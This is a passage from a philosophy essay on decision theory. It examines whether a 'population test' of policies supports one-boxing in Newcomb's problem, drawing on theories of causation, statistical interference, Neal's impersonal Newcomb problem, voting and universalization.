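A defender of Spohn could reply that a predictor who is right 99% of the time usually foresees the outcome even when participants reconsider, so something about each participant must settle well in advance where her thinking will end up. But that something might be a cautious temperament or a fondness for clever arguments rather than a decision. In that case Eells's diagram is right, and the decision comes after whatever the predictor read. Spohn's argument works only for people who made up their minds before the examination and will not reopen the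 question. It treats anyone else's deliberation as finding out what she had already decided, which leaves her nothing to choose.

Neal allows one case in which a person's thinking in front of the boxes could come before the prediction. He argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate each participant's thoughts. On the view that a mind consists in what it does, whatever it is made of, the simulation would be conscious and have the same kind of experience as the participant. A person in front of the boxes could not tell whether she was the participant or the simulation, whose choice determines what goes into the box. Neal concludes that CDT would then recommend taking one box, because her choice might cause the box to be full. He concedes that some will think this breaks the conditions of Newcomb's problem.

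### Someone who had never heard of the problem

Suppose the predictor examines a woman in the morning, and she first hears of the boxes that afternoon. She had no chance to commit herself, and by Burgess's division she is already in the later stage. She still has a policy in the sense the population test requires, because her habits of thought, which the predictor read, dispose her to choose one way or the other. Changing her policy would mean making her a different sort of reasoner before that morning.

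The test's answer for her is that she would probably have found a full box if she had been the sort of person who takes one. Perhaps, then, everyone should adopt a policy of one-boxing now, in case they ever meet such a predictor. Schwarz reads Spohn as recommending this, and objects with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. A demon offers the same two boxes, but she puts the million in the opaque one only if she thinks you would take *both* boxes in the original problem. Everyone should take both boxes from the demon. If she and the predictor are never wrong, the payoffs are:

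| Policy in Newcomb's problem | From the predictor | From the demon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Two-box | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,002,000 |

A person who expects to meet each of them once should prefer to be a two-boxer. A reader of Schwarz's post replied that many people reward those they judge trustworthy, much as the predictor does, and that such demons are rare. That may be so, but the population test can't establish this claim about the world, because it covers only people who are going to face Newcomb's problem. The lecturer knows that his audience will face it, but the woman had no reason to suspect that she would until that afternoon.

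Yudkowsky and Soares would probably call the demon unfair, because it pays for a choice in a different problem. They think a problem is fair if it rewards people for what they will predictably choose in it. Schwarz thinks that, fair or not, the demon's money counts as much as the predictor's when someone is deciding which policy to acquire for an unknown future.

Once the woman is in front of the boxes, she knows which problem she faces, and the demon no longer matters. She also knows that it would have been better to arrive as a one-boxer. But to conclude that she should leave the $1,000 behind, she must also assume that it is rational to act as the best policy would have required, even when it is too late to benefit from having had that policy. Some theories of choice accept this assumption, and causal theorists reject it. The population test gives her no reason to prefer either side.

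## Which matters, the number of people or the change of policy?

An ordinary choice concerns one person's act, while the population test changes the policies of everyone who faces the problem. To see whether the number of people or the change of policy produces the results, we can vary each separately. In the table below, a change of act comes after the predictor has left, and a change of policy comes before she examines anyone. The figures are expected gains or losses per person.

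| What changes | One-boxing instead of two-boxing | Abstaining instead of smoking |
|---|---|---|
| One person's act | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| One person's policy | +$979,000 | −$1,000 |
| Everyone's acts | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Everyone's policies | +$979,000 | −$1,000 |

In the standard problems, the difference between Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion comes entirely from the change of policy. Going from acts to policies turns a loss of $1,000 into a gain of $979,000 in Newcomb's problem and makes no difference in the smoking lesion. None of the figures change when we go from one person to everyone.

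The number of people doesn't matter in Newcomb's problem, because each person's policy affects only her own box. This may be surprising, since numbers often do matter in moral arguments that ask "What if everyone did that?" For example, one person who cuts across a lawn does no visible damage, but a thousand people would wear a path in it.

Imagining a crowd does make the results easier to see. One person either finds the million or doesn't, but if 10,000 people each have a 99% chance, about 9,900 of them will find it. A smoker who imagines only herself giving up can picture joining the healthy non-smokers, but if she imagines everybody giving up, she has to ask what would happen to the 2,060 cases of cancer.

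But a figure for a whole population is not always a good guide to what one member can expect. In the 1980s, philosophers of science argued over when it is, as part of a dispute about what it means for something to be a cause in a population.

### Giere's two hypothetical populations

In 1979 and 1980 the philosopher Ronald Giere proposed an account of causation that closely resembles the population test. Weber and De Vreese (2017), in *Comparative Causation at Multiple Levels and Across Scientific Disciplines*, quote the final version of his definitions. To find out whether a factor *C* causes an effect *E* in a population *U*, imagine two altered copies of *U*. In copy *X*, every member who lacked *C* now has it. In copy *K*, every member who had *C* now lacks it. Then compare how often *E* occurs in each:

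- *C* is a positive causal factor for *E* in *U* if *E* is more frequent in *X* than in *K*.
- *C* is a negative causal factor if *E* is less frequent in *X* than in *K*.
- *C* is causally irrelevant if *E* is equally frequent in both.

For example, "smoking causes lung cancer in Belgium" means that more Belgians would get lung cancer if they all had to smoke than if none were allowed to. In the smoking lesion world, 2,060 people get cancer in both copies, so smoking is causally irrelevant to cancer there.

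Weber and De Vreese use sheep to illustrate the difference between correlation and causation. Black sheep have two copies of a certain gene variant and white sheep have at most one, so colour and genes are perfectly correlated. But dyeing every sheep in a flock black wouldn't give any of them the variant. Breeders know this from biology rather than from the correlation, which would be the same whichever way the influence ran. Similarly, the population test yields a result only once someone has said what the predictor responds to and what the lesion does.

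In Newcomb's problem, where *E* is finding a full box, *C* is causally irrelevant if it is the act of taking one box, but a positive causal factor if it is the policy of one-boxing, held from before the examination. The population test is Giere's comparison with policies as the factor and average winnings as the effect.

Under Giere's definitions, causal claims are also relative to a population. Weber and De Vreese use Daniel Steel's example of aflatoxin B1, a toxin that causes liver cancer in rats and humans but not in mice. Likewise, a new policy of one-boxing causes full boxes only among people the predictor has not yet examined.

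### Sober's butterflies

In *Frequency-Dependent Causation* (1982), Elliott Sober objected to Giere's account, using cases where a trait's effect depends on how common it is. His main example, which Mayo (1986) quotes in *Understanding Frequency-Dependent Causation*, concerns a species of butterfly that blue jays like to eat. Some of these butterflies look like monarchs, which jays find distasteful. When these mimics are rare, the disguise works and they have 10 offspring each, while the others have 5. If mimics became common, they too would have only 5.

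Sober gives no figures for the cases in between. Suppose that the number of offspring per mimic falls in a straight line from 10 to 5 as mimics go from very rare to universal:

| Share of mimics | Offspring per mimic | Offspring per non-mimic | Average for the species |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 5 | 5 |
| 10% | 9.5 | 5 | 5.45 |
| 50% | 7.5 | 5 | 6.25 |
| 90% | 5.5 | 5 | 5.45 |
| 100% | 5 | – | 5 |

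When a tenth of the species are mimics, mimicry gives a butterfly 4.5 extra offspring. But under Giere's definitions, we compare a species made up entirely of mimics with one that has none. Butterflies in both average 5 offspring, so by his account mimicry has no effect on reproduction. Sober thought this plainly wrong, since natural selection favours the mimics.

Giere replied in 1984 that his original account did not cover such cases, and he extended it. His extended version alters only a small group within the species, so that the overall share of mimics barely changes. If ten butterflies out of 1,000 all became mimics, they would have about 9.5 offspring each, compared with 5 each if none of them were mimics. Mayo objects that a small group may not be typical. The rarer the trait, the smaller the group has to be, and the more likely the trait is to affect the group differently from the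 species as a whole.

Collier (1983), in a defence of Giere also called *Frequency-Dependent Causation*, preferred to keep the account and limit the claims. He discussed an example he credited to Sober, about spectators at a baseball game. Someone who stands up sees better, but if everyone stands, nobody sees better than when all were sitting. Collier concluded that standing improves the view for some smaller groups, such as the back row, but not for the crowd as a whole. Mayo thinks this gives up too much. Winning a Nobel Prize raises a scientist's salary, and it would be odd to deny that this holds for American scientists in general just because the prize would bring no advantage if they all had one.

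Mayo's own solution is to have the members of the population take turns. She illustrates it with laboratory mice, whose blood pressure rises if they are still in the cage when most of their cage-mates have gone. Researchers who compared all the mice inside their cages with all the mice outside would miss the effect. They would find it if they gave each mouse a turn among the last to leave and averaged the results. In the same way, she argues, Giere's first population should make each butterfly a mimic in turn, while mimics are rare. The average is then 10 (or somewhat less with the invented figures above), compared with 5 for butterflies without the advantage.

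Sober (1985) maintained in *What Would Happen if Everyone Did It?* that his criticisms still stood. Mayo answered in *How Everyone Can Have a Rare Property* that all parties had misread Giere's hypothetical populations.

Taking turns gives the right answer about what mimicry does for a butterfly, but it abandons the idea of everyone changing together and so loses one of the attractions of Giere's account. Weber and De Vreese point out that Giere's two populations matter to policy makers, who could create them with a ban or a compulsory vaccination, but no policy maker could create a population where everyone has a rare trait at once.

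It seems better to separate two questions. A spectator deciding whether to stand wants to know how standing will affect her view, given what the others are doing. A stadium manager deciding whether to take out the seats wants to know what will happen if everyone stands. The population test concerns the manager's question, but a person facing Newcomb's boxes is in the spectator's position.

### When the two questions have the same answer

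Statisticians say there is interference when one person's outcome depends on how other people are treated. Bhadra and Schweinberger (2025), in *Causal Inference Under Network Interference*, express its absence in symbols. Let *xᵢ* be person *i*'s policy, with 1 for one-boxing and 0 for two-boxing, and let *x*₋ᵢ be the list of everyone else's policies. Her outcome is *yᵢ*(*xᵢ*; *x*₋ᵢ), which we can take to be her expected winnings. There is no interference if

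*yᵢ*(*xᵢ*; *x*₋ᵢ) = *yᵢ*(*xᵢ*; *x*′₋ᵢ)

for every person *i*, either policy *xᵢ*, and any two lists *x*₋ᵢ and *x*′₋ᵢ. In other words, whatever the others do, she gets the same.

Without this condition, each of 10,000 people has 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible outcomes, one for every combination of policies in the population. With it, each has only two, *yᵢ*(1) and *yᵢ*(0), and the average effect of a person's own policy is

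(1/*N*) Σ [*yᵢ*(1) − *yᵢ*(0)].

The population test compares everyone one-boxing with everyone two-boxing:

(1/*N*) Σ [*yᵢ*(1; all others 1) − *yᵢ*(0; all others 0)].

If there is no interference, *yᵢ*(1; all others 1) equals *yᵢ*(1), and *yᵢ*(0; all others 0) equals *yᵢ*(0). The population contrast therefore equals the average individual effect.

If there is interference, each term of the population contrast has two parts:

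[*yᵢ*(1; all others 1) − *yᵢ*(0; all others 1)] + [*yᵢ*(0; all others 1) − *yᵢ*(0; all others 0)]

The first bracket is what a person gains by changing when everyone else has changed. The second is how everyone else's change affects her if she doesn't change. At the baseball game, let 1 mean standing and 0 mean sitting. Suppose a spectator rates her view 6 out of 10 when everyone sits or everyone stands, 9 when she alone stands, and 1 when she alone sits. The first bracket is 6 − 1 = 5 and the second is 1 − 6 = −5, so the population contrast is zero. Yet standing gains her 3 points if the others sit and 5 if they stand. If standing also made everyone's legs ache a little, sitting would do better on the population test, although each spectator would still see much better by standing.

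Interference can also make the population contrast larger than the individual effect. *Causal Inference* (2025) notes that a person's risk from an infectious disease may depend on whether others in her community are vaccinated. If they all are, the disease may never reach her, so her own vaccination may do little for her, even though vaccinating the whole town does a great deal. Similarly, according to *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026), encouraging one person to quit social media can affect another person's mental health, so the effect of one user quitting may differ from the effect of everyone quitting.

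Hu, Li and Wager (2021), in *Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference*, separate a treatment's effect on the person who receives it from its total effect on everyone else. With 100 mimics among 1,000 butterflies, one more mimic gains about 4.5 offspring from its disguise. It also makes the disguise slightly less effective, so the other 100 mimics lose 0.005 offspring each, or 0.5 in total, and the species gains about 4. With 500 mimics, the newcomer gains 2.5 and the others lose 2.5 in total. Hu and colleagues prove that, when treatments are assigned independently at random, the two effects add up to the effect of slightly raising everyone's chance of treatment. Without interference, the effect on others is zero, so the sum is just the effect on the recipient.

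Both standard problems meet the no-interference condition, which is why adding people made no difference in the table at the start of this section. The condition would fail if a predictor filled every box according to what most people would do.

Even without interference, the population contrast gives only an average. A drug that saved a hundred patients and killed a hundred others would be causally irrelevant to survival by Giere's definitions, even though it determined whether each of those two hundred people lived. The $979,000 in Newcomb's problem is also an average of different individual effects. Suppose the predictor's mistakes are fixed in advance, so that 100 people will find an empty box and another 100 a full one whatever their policies are. These 200 people each lose $1,000 by being one-boxers, while the remaining 9,800 each gain $999,000, so the average gain is $979,000. A person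 who doesn't know which group she is in can reasonably use the average. If she learned that she was one of the 200, she would be better off as a two-boxer.

### Cartwright on good and bad strategies

Giere explains what it means for a policy to have an effect. In *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, Cartwright (1979) connects claims about such effects to advice. She begins with a letter from TIAA, which sells life insurance to college teachers. TIAA wrote that the people it insures live longer on average than customers of commercial companies that serve the general public, but that it would not be true to tell her she would live longer if she owned a TIAA life insurance policy.

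Buying TIAA insurance is therefore a bad strategy for living longer. Its customers do live longer, but probably because they are college teachers, who live longer than most people whether or not they are insured. If everyone bought a TIAA policy, the average lifespan of its customers would fall to that of the general public, much as the cancer rate among abstainers would rise to 20.6% if everyone abstained.

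Cartwright holds that whether a strategy is effective is a matter of fact, independent of what it costs or what anyone wants. Canal builders discovered that spraying oil on swamps stopped the spread of malaria and that burying contaminated blankets did not. Both findings would have been true even if the builders had not cared about malaria. Cartwright argues that correlations alone cannot account for the difference between effective and ineffective strategies, because that difference depends on what causes what.

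Her rule for telling them apart is to hold the other causes fixed. Let *S* be the strategy and *G* the goal, and let each *Kⱼ* be one possible combination of the other factors that cause or prevent *G*. The strategy is effective if

Σ P(*G* | *S*, *Kⱼ*) P(*Kⱼ*) > Σ P(*G* | *Kⱼ*) P(*Kⱼ*).

The important feature is the weight P(*Kⱼ*), the probability of the background factors before taking the strategy into account. In the smoking lesion, the strategy is abstaining, the goal is avoiding cancer, and the only other cause is the lesion, which 20% of people have. The left side is 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.794. The right side is also 0.794, because people with the lesion have the same risk whether or not they smoke, and so do people without it. Abstaining is therefore not an effective way to avoid cancer. A follower of EDT who used the rate of avoiding cancer among abstainers, 96.35%, would in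 effect weight the factors by how common they are among abstainers.

Which factors to hold fixed is a causal question. Cartwright's example is the University of California at Berkeley, whose graduate school rejected a larger share of its women applicants than of its men. Most departments rejected women at the same rate as men or a lower one, but women tended to apply to departments that rejected most applicants, which produced the overall difference. This is a defence against the charge of discrimination because applying to such a department makes rejection more likely. If the difference had disappeared when researchers sorted applicants by how well they roller-skated, nobody would have accepted that as a defence.

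In Newcomb's problem, the result of Cartwright's rule depends on which strategy we evaluate. Suppose first that *S* is the act of taking one box, and the goal is for the box to be full. We hold the prediction fixed because it is one of the other causes. The box is then just as likely to be full whatever the person does, so the act is not effective. Cartwright observes that her formula has the same structure as one that Skyrms had proposed for Newcomb's paradox.

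Now suppose that *S* is having a policy of one-boxing before the examination. The prediction is then an effect of the policy, and Cartwright's test for causes does not hold fixed the effects of the proposed cause. In the population where half the people one-box, the policy raises the probability of a full box from 50% to 99%, so it is an effective strategy.

### What this does for the population test

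The population test therefore has a better foundation than a simple wish to one-box and smoke. It is used to compare populations in the way Giere did to define a cause, and it addresses the same causal question about policies in both problems, so someone who relies on it is not following EDT in one and CDT in the other. Its result is a causal effect of the policy, whereas the wealth of one-boxers and the health of abstainers just reflect who happens to be in each group. If there is no interference, the result is also the average effect on the people who hold that policy.

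The result can also support advice to a whole population. According to *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (2021), the relevant effect for deciding whether to extend a treatment to everyone is the effect of treating everyone instead of no one. The policy-maker in Sjölander's model makes that kind of choice by imposing one decision theory on a whole population.

None of this shows that a person standing in front of the boxes should evaluate policies instead of acts. Giere's definitions and Cartwright's rule apply to acts as well as policies, so a causal theorist can accept what they imply about policies and still take both boxes. To answer her, a one-boxer needs an argument that a rational person should choose between policies, and a theory of causation does not supply one.

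## What if the prediction is about the whole group?

In both standard problems, nobody's winnings or health depends on anyone else's policy. Neal describes a variant, the impersonal Newcomb problem, where everyone's winnings depend on what most people do. The predictor estimates what share of the population would take one box, and makes the same prediction for every participant. She puts $1,000,000 in every opaque box if the share is more than half, and leaves them all empty if it is less than half. Each transparent box still holds $1,000.

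Let *q* be the share of one-boxers. Participants don't know *q*, but they have good evidence that it is either *R* or 1 − *R*, for some *R* above one half. If *R* is 0.8, then either 80% of people take one box and every opaque box is full, or 20% do and every opaque box is empty.

Neal thinks someone could stage this. The predictor starts with a guess at *q*, convinces a sample of people that they are playing the game with the corresponding *R*, and watches what they choose. If the share of one-boxers is close to her guess, she keeps it, and otherwise she tries another. She has to deceive the people in her sample, because nobody knows yet whether the guess is right. Once she has a guess that fits, what she tells the real participants is true. The participants should know little about the population they come from, and Neal suggests Canadians who have bought a can of tomato soup in the last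 week.

### Why your own choice is evidence about the majority

Suppose a participant knows only the rules and the value of *R*. She gives *q* = *R* and *q* = 1 − *R* a probability of one half each. She also regards herself as typical, so if 80% of people take one box, she thinks there is an 80% chance that she will. By Bayes' rule, her probability that most people one-box, given that she does, is

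P(*q* = *R* | one-box) = 0.5*R* / [0.5*R* + 0.5(1 − *R*)] = *R*.

The same calculation for two-boxing gives P(*q* = 1 − *R* | two-box) = *R*. Whatever she does, she should then believe with probability *R* that the majority did the same, and so that the prediction fits her choice. With *R* = 0.8, EDT compares:

- One-boxing: 0.8 × $1,000,000 = $800,000
- Two-boxing: 0.2 × $1,001,000 + 0.8 × $1,000 = $201,000

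As in the standard problem, EDT recommends taking one box and CDT recommends taking both.

To see where the $800,000 and the $201,000 come from, imagine two towns of 10,000 people, one with a large majority of one-boxers and the other with a large majority of two-boxers. A participant doesn't know which town she lives in.

| | Town where 80% one-box | Town where 20% one-box | Both towns together |
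|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 8,000 win $1,000,000 each | 2,000 win nothing | Average $800,000 |
| Two-boxers | 2,000 win $1,001,000 each | 8,000 win $1,000 each | Average $201,000 |

Within each town, two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. One-boxers are richer on average only because most of them live in the rich town. The overall difference in the Berkeley admissions figures likewise came from where people had applied.

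One-boxers often ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they're so clever. Neal points out that this taunt doesn't work here, because if anyone finds a million dollars in the opaque box, everyone does. Two-boxers expect to be poor and one-boxers expect to be rich, but within any one population the two-boxers are always richer.

### The population test and the one-person test disagree

Suppose the lecturer persuades everyone to adopt the same policy before the predictor takes her sample. If they all one-box, each wins $1,000,000. If they all two-box, each wins $1,000. The population test therefore favours one-boxing by $999,000 per person. (In neither case is *q* equal to 0.8 or 0.2, but that matters no more here than uniform populations did in the standard problem.)

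Now suppose he persuades only one person. If 8,000 of the 10,000 people were going to one-box, the boxes will be full whatever she does, and if 2,000 were, they will be empty. A policy of one-boxing costs her $1,000, even if she adopts it long before the prediction. In the standard problem, the same change was worth $979,000 to her. The no-interference condition fails here. When everyone switches to one-boxing, each person gains $1,000,000 from other people's switching and loses $1,000 from her own, for a net gain of $999,000.

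One person's policy could matter if the population were almost evenly split. Suppose that participants know nothing about *q* and think every possible number of one-boxers among the others equally likely, and that the predictor surveys all *N* participants. Then one person's policy has a 1 in *N* chance of deciding whether the boxes are full. One-boxing gains her $1,000,000/*N* on average and costs her $1,000, so it pays in a group of fewer than 1,000 people. In a group of 10,000, it gains her an average of $100, which is less than the $1,000 it costs.

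A follower of CDT would pay a great deal to commit herself to one-boxing before a standard prediction, but she wouldn't accept the commitment even for free before an impersonal one. She would gladly sign a contract that bound her only if everyone else signed too, though she would still want to get out of it afterwards. This makes the impersonal problem a case of collective action, where everyone does better if they all take one box, but each does better still by taking both. The population test shows what a group has reason to agree on, which here differs from what any member has reason to do for her own sake.

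### Alice, Sue and the voters

The best-known problem of this kind is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Neal's version, Alice and Sue are embezzlers who have each authorised a payment of $1,000,000 to the other. On the morning of the payments, each learns that she can cancel hers and pay herself $1,000 instead. They can't communicate, they will never meet again, and neither cares what happens to the other.

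| | Sue leaves the payment alone | Sue takes $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice leaves the payment alone | $1,000,000 each | Alice $0, Sue $1,001,000 |
| Alice takes $1,000 | Alice $1,001,000, Sue $0 | $1,000 each |

Alice's payoffs are those of Newcomb's problem, with Sue's choice in place of the prediction. David Lewis argued in 1979 that each faces a Newcomb problem, because each is a rough simulation of the other. If both leave the $1,000, each gets $999,000 more than if both take it. But if only Alice changes her policy from taking the $1,000 to leaving it, she loses $1,000 and Sue gains a million.

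EDT recommends leaving the payment even if Alice's choice is only faint evidence about Sue's. Neal supposes that Alice knows about as much as if she had watched 2*a* similar people face the dilemma and half of them had left the payment. Her own choice then raises or lowers her probability that Sue will leave the payment by 1/(4*a* + 2). EDT favours leaving it as long as that figure is above 0.0005, which is true when 2*a* is below about 1,000. When 2*a* is 100, the expected value of leaving the payment is still about $8,900 higher under EDT.

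Neal disagrees with Lewis about which Newcomb problem this is. Sue's choice is evidence about Alice only because both are embezzlers of a certain type, and it would be equally good evidence about any other embezzler of that type. There is no prediction about Alice in particular, so he compares the dilemma to the impersonal problem. If would-be embezzlers from one population paired up at random, those who took the $1,000 would end up $1,000 richer on average than those who left it. Those who left it could come out ahead only if people were paired within groups that had different habits, as in the two towns. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group leave the $1,000. Across both groups, people who leave it average $680,000 and people who take it average $321,000, although within each group the takers do better by $1,000.

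Voting is an even closer parallel. Neal imagines a referendum that passes only if more than half of those *eligible* vote yes. Someone who wants it to pass but would rather not go to the polling station is in nearly the same position as a participant who wants a full box but would like the extra $1,000. One vote hardly ever decides the result, but by EDT's reasoning, her decision to go is evidence that more like-minded people are going.

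This is a puzzle only if the voter is selfish. Neal cites Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan, who showed in 2007 that someone who cares about her fellow citizens has a causal reason to vote. In a larger electorate her vote is less likely to be decisive, but more people benefit if it is. The same holds for the boxes. With 10,000 people and a 1 in 10,000 chance of being decisive, a policy of one-boxing costs the person who adopts it $1,000 and is worth an expected $1,000,000 to the population. A generous follower of CDT would adopt it. But if she knew that *q* was 0.8 or 0.2, she would have no chance of being decisive, so generosity would give her no reason to one-box.

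### "What if everyone did that?"

Ethicists have long asked what would happen if everyone did the same. Marcus Singer defended an argument based on this question in *Generalization in Ethics* (1961): if the consequences of everyone's doing something would be disastrous, then nobody ought to do it without a special justification. In *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965), David Lyons found that the results of such arguments depend heavily on how the act is described. For example, every opaque box would be empty if everyone took both boxes, but nobody would lose anything if everyone took both boxes *only when a safe majority was taking one*. Lyons argued that once the description includes everything that affects the outcome, including what other people are doing, asking what would happen if everyone did it gives the same answers as asking what the single act would do. If he was right,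 the population test can give a different answer from the one-person test here only because it describes policies without mentioning how many others hold them.

In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) investigated whether ordinary people reason this way. They studied what they call threshold problems, in which an act harms nobody if a few people do it and harms everyone if many do. The impersonal Newcomb problem is one of these. In a population of 10,000, up to 4,999 people can take both boxes without harming anyone, but one more would end the one-boxing majority.

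Their main story was about 20 holidaymakers who fish in a lake. A new hook would let each of them catch far more. If fewer than three people use it, it does no damage, but if more than seven do, the fish will die out by the end of the summer. John wants to use the hook, and he knows that nobody else will. In one version, the others aren't interested in catching more fish. In the other, they would all like to, but have decided against it because they worry about the fish. John would do no harm by using the hook in either version, but 76% of participants thought it acceptable when nobody else was interested, compared with 44% when everybody was.

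A second experiment kept the number of interested people the same and varied whether the lake had a threshold. Without a threshold, 93% of participants thought John could use the hook, compared with 51% when there was one. The other holidaymakers objected to the hook equally in both versions, so participants can't simply have been copying their disapproval.

Levine and colleagues turn this reasoning into a formula. Let *n* be the number of people who would do something if they felt free to, and *U*(*n*) the total benefit to everyone if they all did it. The probability that someone judges the act acceptable is

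1 / (1 + e^(*τ*[*U*(0) − *U*(*n*)] + *β*)),

where *τ* measures how much the outcome matters to her judgement and *β* how strict she is when the outcomes are about equal. Counting only interested people avoids an old objection. If everyone became a dentist, society would collapse, but it isn't wrong to be a dentist, because few people want to be one even though all are free to. In the impersonal problem, nearly everyone who cares only about money would take both boxes if she felt free to, so by this formula two-boxing comes out as wrong. Smoking in the lesion world comes out as acceptable, because it harms nobody.

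Many people judge this way, but most participants in an experiment with the fishing story did not. In the experiment, 350 people each judged six versions of the story with different numbers of interested fishermen. Of these participants, 55% found John's act acceptable every time and 18% never did. The remaining 27% changed their answers, mostly at the point where more people were interested than the lake could support. Children aged 4 to 11 showed a similar but weak tendency when the story was about taking stones from a path. Of the 180 who heard both versions, 143 gave the same answer to each, 26 changed their answer in the expected direction and 11 in the opposite one.

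An earlier study, Quattrone and Tversky's *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (1984), looked at what people would do rather than what they thought acceptable. It gave 315 undergraduates one of two theories about who decides an election. According to *Quattrone and Tversky*, a set of student notes on Wikisum, each student imagined supporting one of two parties with 4 million supporters each, in a country that also had 4 million independents. The first theory was that supporters of both parties would turn out at equal rates and the independents would decide the result. The second was that the independents would split evenly and the party with the better turnout would win. A single vote has the same causal effect under both theories, but only under the second is a supporter's decision to vote a sign that her party will win. Students who read the second theory were more likely to say they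 would vote.

This looks like EDT, although the students were answering a questionnaire rather than voting. Some of them may also have made a causal mistake, in which case they weren't choosing an act for its value as evidence. According to Wikisum, those who read the turnout theory were more likely to think that their own decision would affect other supporters.

Neither set of experiments shows that a self-interested person should follow the population test. Levine and colleagues asked whether John's act was morally acceptable, not whether it was in his interest. To test whose losses people had in mind, they also used a version in which John runs a tour boat and wants to use a new motor oil that would kill the fish if everyone used it. John would lose nothing if the fish died, but participants still objected more when the fishermen were interested in the oil too. Then 42% found his using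 it acceptable, compared with 71% when the fishermen weren't interested. People were thinking about everyone on the lake, whereas a participant in Newcomb's problem cares only about her own money. The review *Contractualist Moral Cognition* likens asking what would happen if everybody did something to working out what all of us could agree to. That describes what the box-takers would agree to, but it doesn't explain why a selfish person should keep to an agreement nobody has made.

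Quattrone and Tversky's other experiment also makes it harder to cite such intuitions in favour of the test. They had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in cold water, exercise, and then hold it in the water again. Some had learned that people who live long tolerate the cold better after exercise, and others that they tolerate it worse. On the second attempt, the students' tolerance changed in the direction they had learned was a sign of long life. Their situation resembles the smoking lesion. If all 38 had kept their arms in the water longer, none of them would have lived longer, so the population test gives no support to what they did. People seem to be just as drawn to producing good news when the test counts against it.

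### Who is "everyone"?

In the impersonal problem, the verdict can depend on how many people change policy together. Suppose the predictor surveys all 10,000 people, and that whenever only some of them change policy, 4,000 of those who don't take one box and the rest of them take both.

| Who changes policy | One-boxers if they all one-box | One-boxers if they all two-box | Gain per person from one-boxing |
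|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | +$999,000 |
| 2,000 people who reason alike | 6,000 | 4,000 | +$999,000 |
| 500 people who reason alike | 4,500 | 4,000 | −$1,000 |
| One person | 4,001 | 4,000 | −$1,000 |

The outsiders' choices matter as well as the group's size. If 6,000 outsiders rather than 4,000 took one box, the boxes would be full whatever the group of 2,000 did, and each member would lose $1,000 by one-boxing.

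If "everyone" means all human beings, the result is the same as in the first row, because the 10,000 are among them. "Everyone who faces the problem" is ambiguous when the predictor uses a sample, because the people in the sample only *think* they are playing for money. If they count, a general change to one-boxing fills the boxes. If only the real participants count, the change comes too late, because she recruits them after she has her estimate, and it costs each of them $1,000.

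"Everyone who reasons as you do" seems the most natural group for someone deciding what to do, but people can reason more or less as you do. If the group includes only people who share your every thought, they will certainly choose as you do, but there may be no such people among the buyers of tomato soup. Widening it to those who share your general outlook might give a group of 2,000, but many of them will choose differently. Levine and colleagues notice a similar difficulty with the rule. When John uses the hook on 17 July, an observer could generalise his rule to everybody, to everybody called John, or to everybody on 17 July.

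An example of Neal's shows how much can depend on the choice. A voter is both tolerant, which inclines people to be liberal, and conscientious, which inclines them to be conservative. Her tolerance outweighs her conscientiousness, so she supports the liberal candidate. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the electorate has 6,000 conscientious people, 2,000 of them liberals, and 4,000 others, 3,500 of them liberals. Suppose also that anyone outside the group that acts together has an even chance of voting.

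| Who acts together | If they all vote | If they all stay at home |
|---|---|---|
| All liberals | Liberal wins, 5,500 to 2,250 | Conservative wins, 2,250 to 0 |
| All conscientious people | Conservative wins, 4,250 to 3,750 | Liberal wins, 1,750 to 250 |
| The whole electorate | Liberal wins, 5,500 to 4,500 | Nobody votes |

Under the population test, she should vote if "everyone" means liberals and stay at home if it means conscientious people. She belongs to both groups, and the test doesn't specify which one to use.

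A follower of EDT can answer this, because the group consists of whichever people her choice is evidence about. In Neal's story, she thinks conscientious people decide whether to vote much as she does, while the rest decide on impulse. The conscientious people mostly oppose her candidate, and her voting would be evidence of a high turnout among them, so under EDT she should stay at home even if voting is no trouble. Neal finds this reasoning bizarre, and suspects EDT's advice about ordinary elections appeals to people only because it agrees with their sense of civic duty.

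### Is there still a case for taking one box?

The best defence of one-boxing in the impersonal problem doesn't rely on the population test. A participant doesn't know which town she lives in. Most people who take one box live in a rich town and most who take two live in a poor one, and she has no reason to think she is unusual. Her choice is therefore evidence about which town she lives in, even if she examines her inclinations first. In a passage about the Prisoner's Dilemma that Neal quotes, Arif Ahmed supposes that two people deliberate in the same way, with an outcome that is partly a matter of chance. Neither can tell what she will decide until she has decided, so her decision remains evidence about the other person's up to the last moment.

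Neal accepts that her choice is evidence but denies that this gives her a reason to one-box. He asks what could make it evidence in a game where the population is the adults of Toronto and *R* is 0.8. The city's climate might affect how people think, or many Torontonians might be related or have read the same book from the same shop. She doesn't need to list every possible influence, because taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whichever ones are present. He suspects that people who would smoke in the lesion world but take one box here are misled by the complicated mix of possible causes. He calls this "quasi-magical thinking", a term from the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky.

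That diagnosis may fit some one-boxers, but it won't worry a convinced follower of EDT, who already agrees that nothing she does will fill the box. A harder question for her is what she would do if a friend offered to tell her how the majority had chosen. Once she knew, EDT would advise her to take both boxes, whichever way the majority had gone. Shafir and Tversky infer that she should take both without being told, and Neal agrees. They reason that if an option is better whatever the facts are, it is also better when you don't know them.

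Ahmed rejects this step in his reply to a similar argument. Her act is a sign of what is in the box before she hears the news but not afterwards, so she faces two different problems and may rationally solve them differently. Anyone who calls this change irrelevant because her act never had any causal influence is assuming that only causal influence matters, which Ahmed disputes.

His reply is consistent, but it implies that she should pay to avoid learning what is in the boxes. If she lets her friend speak, she thinks there is a one-half probability that he will say the boxes are full, and she expects to take both either way, so her expected payoff is $501,000. If she refuses to listen and takes one box, EDT puts her expected payoff at $800,000. Provided that accepting the offer is not itself evidence about the majority, she should therefore be willing to pay her friend up to $299,000 to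 keep quiet. Yet if he spoke, the boxes would hold the same amount and she would leave with $1,000 more.

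## Does the test agree with theories that choose policies?

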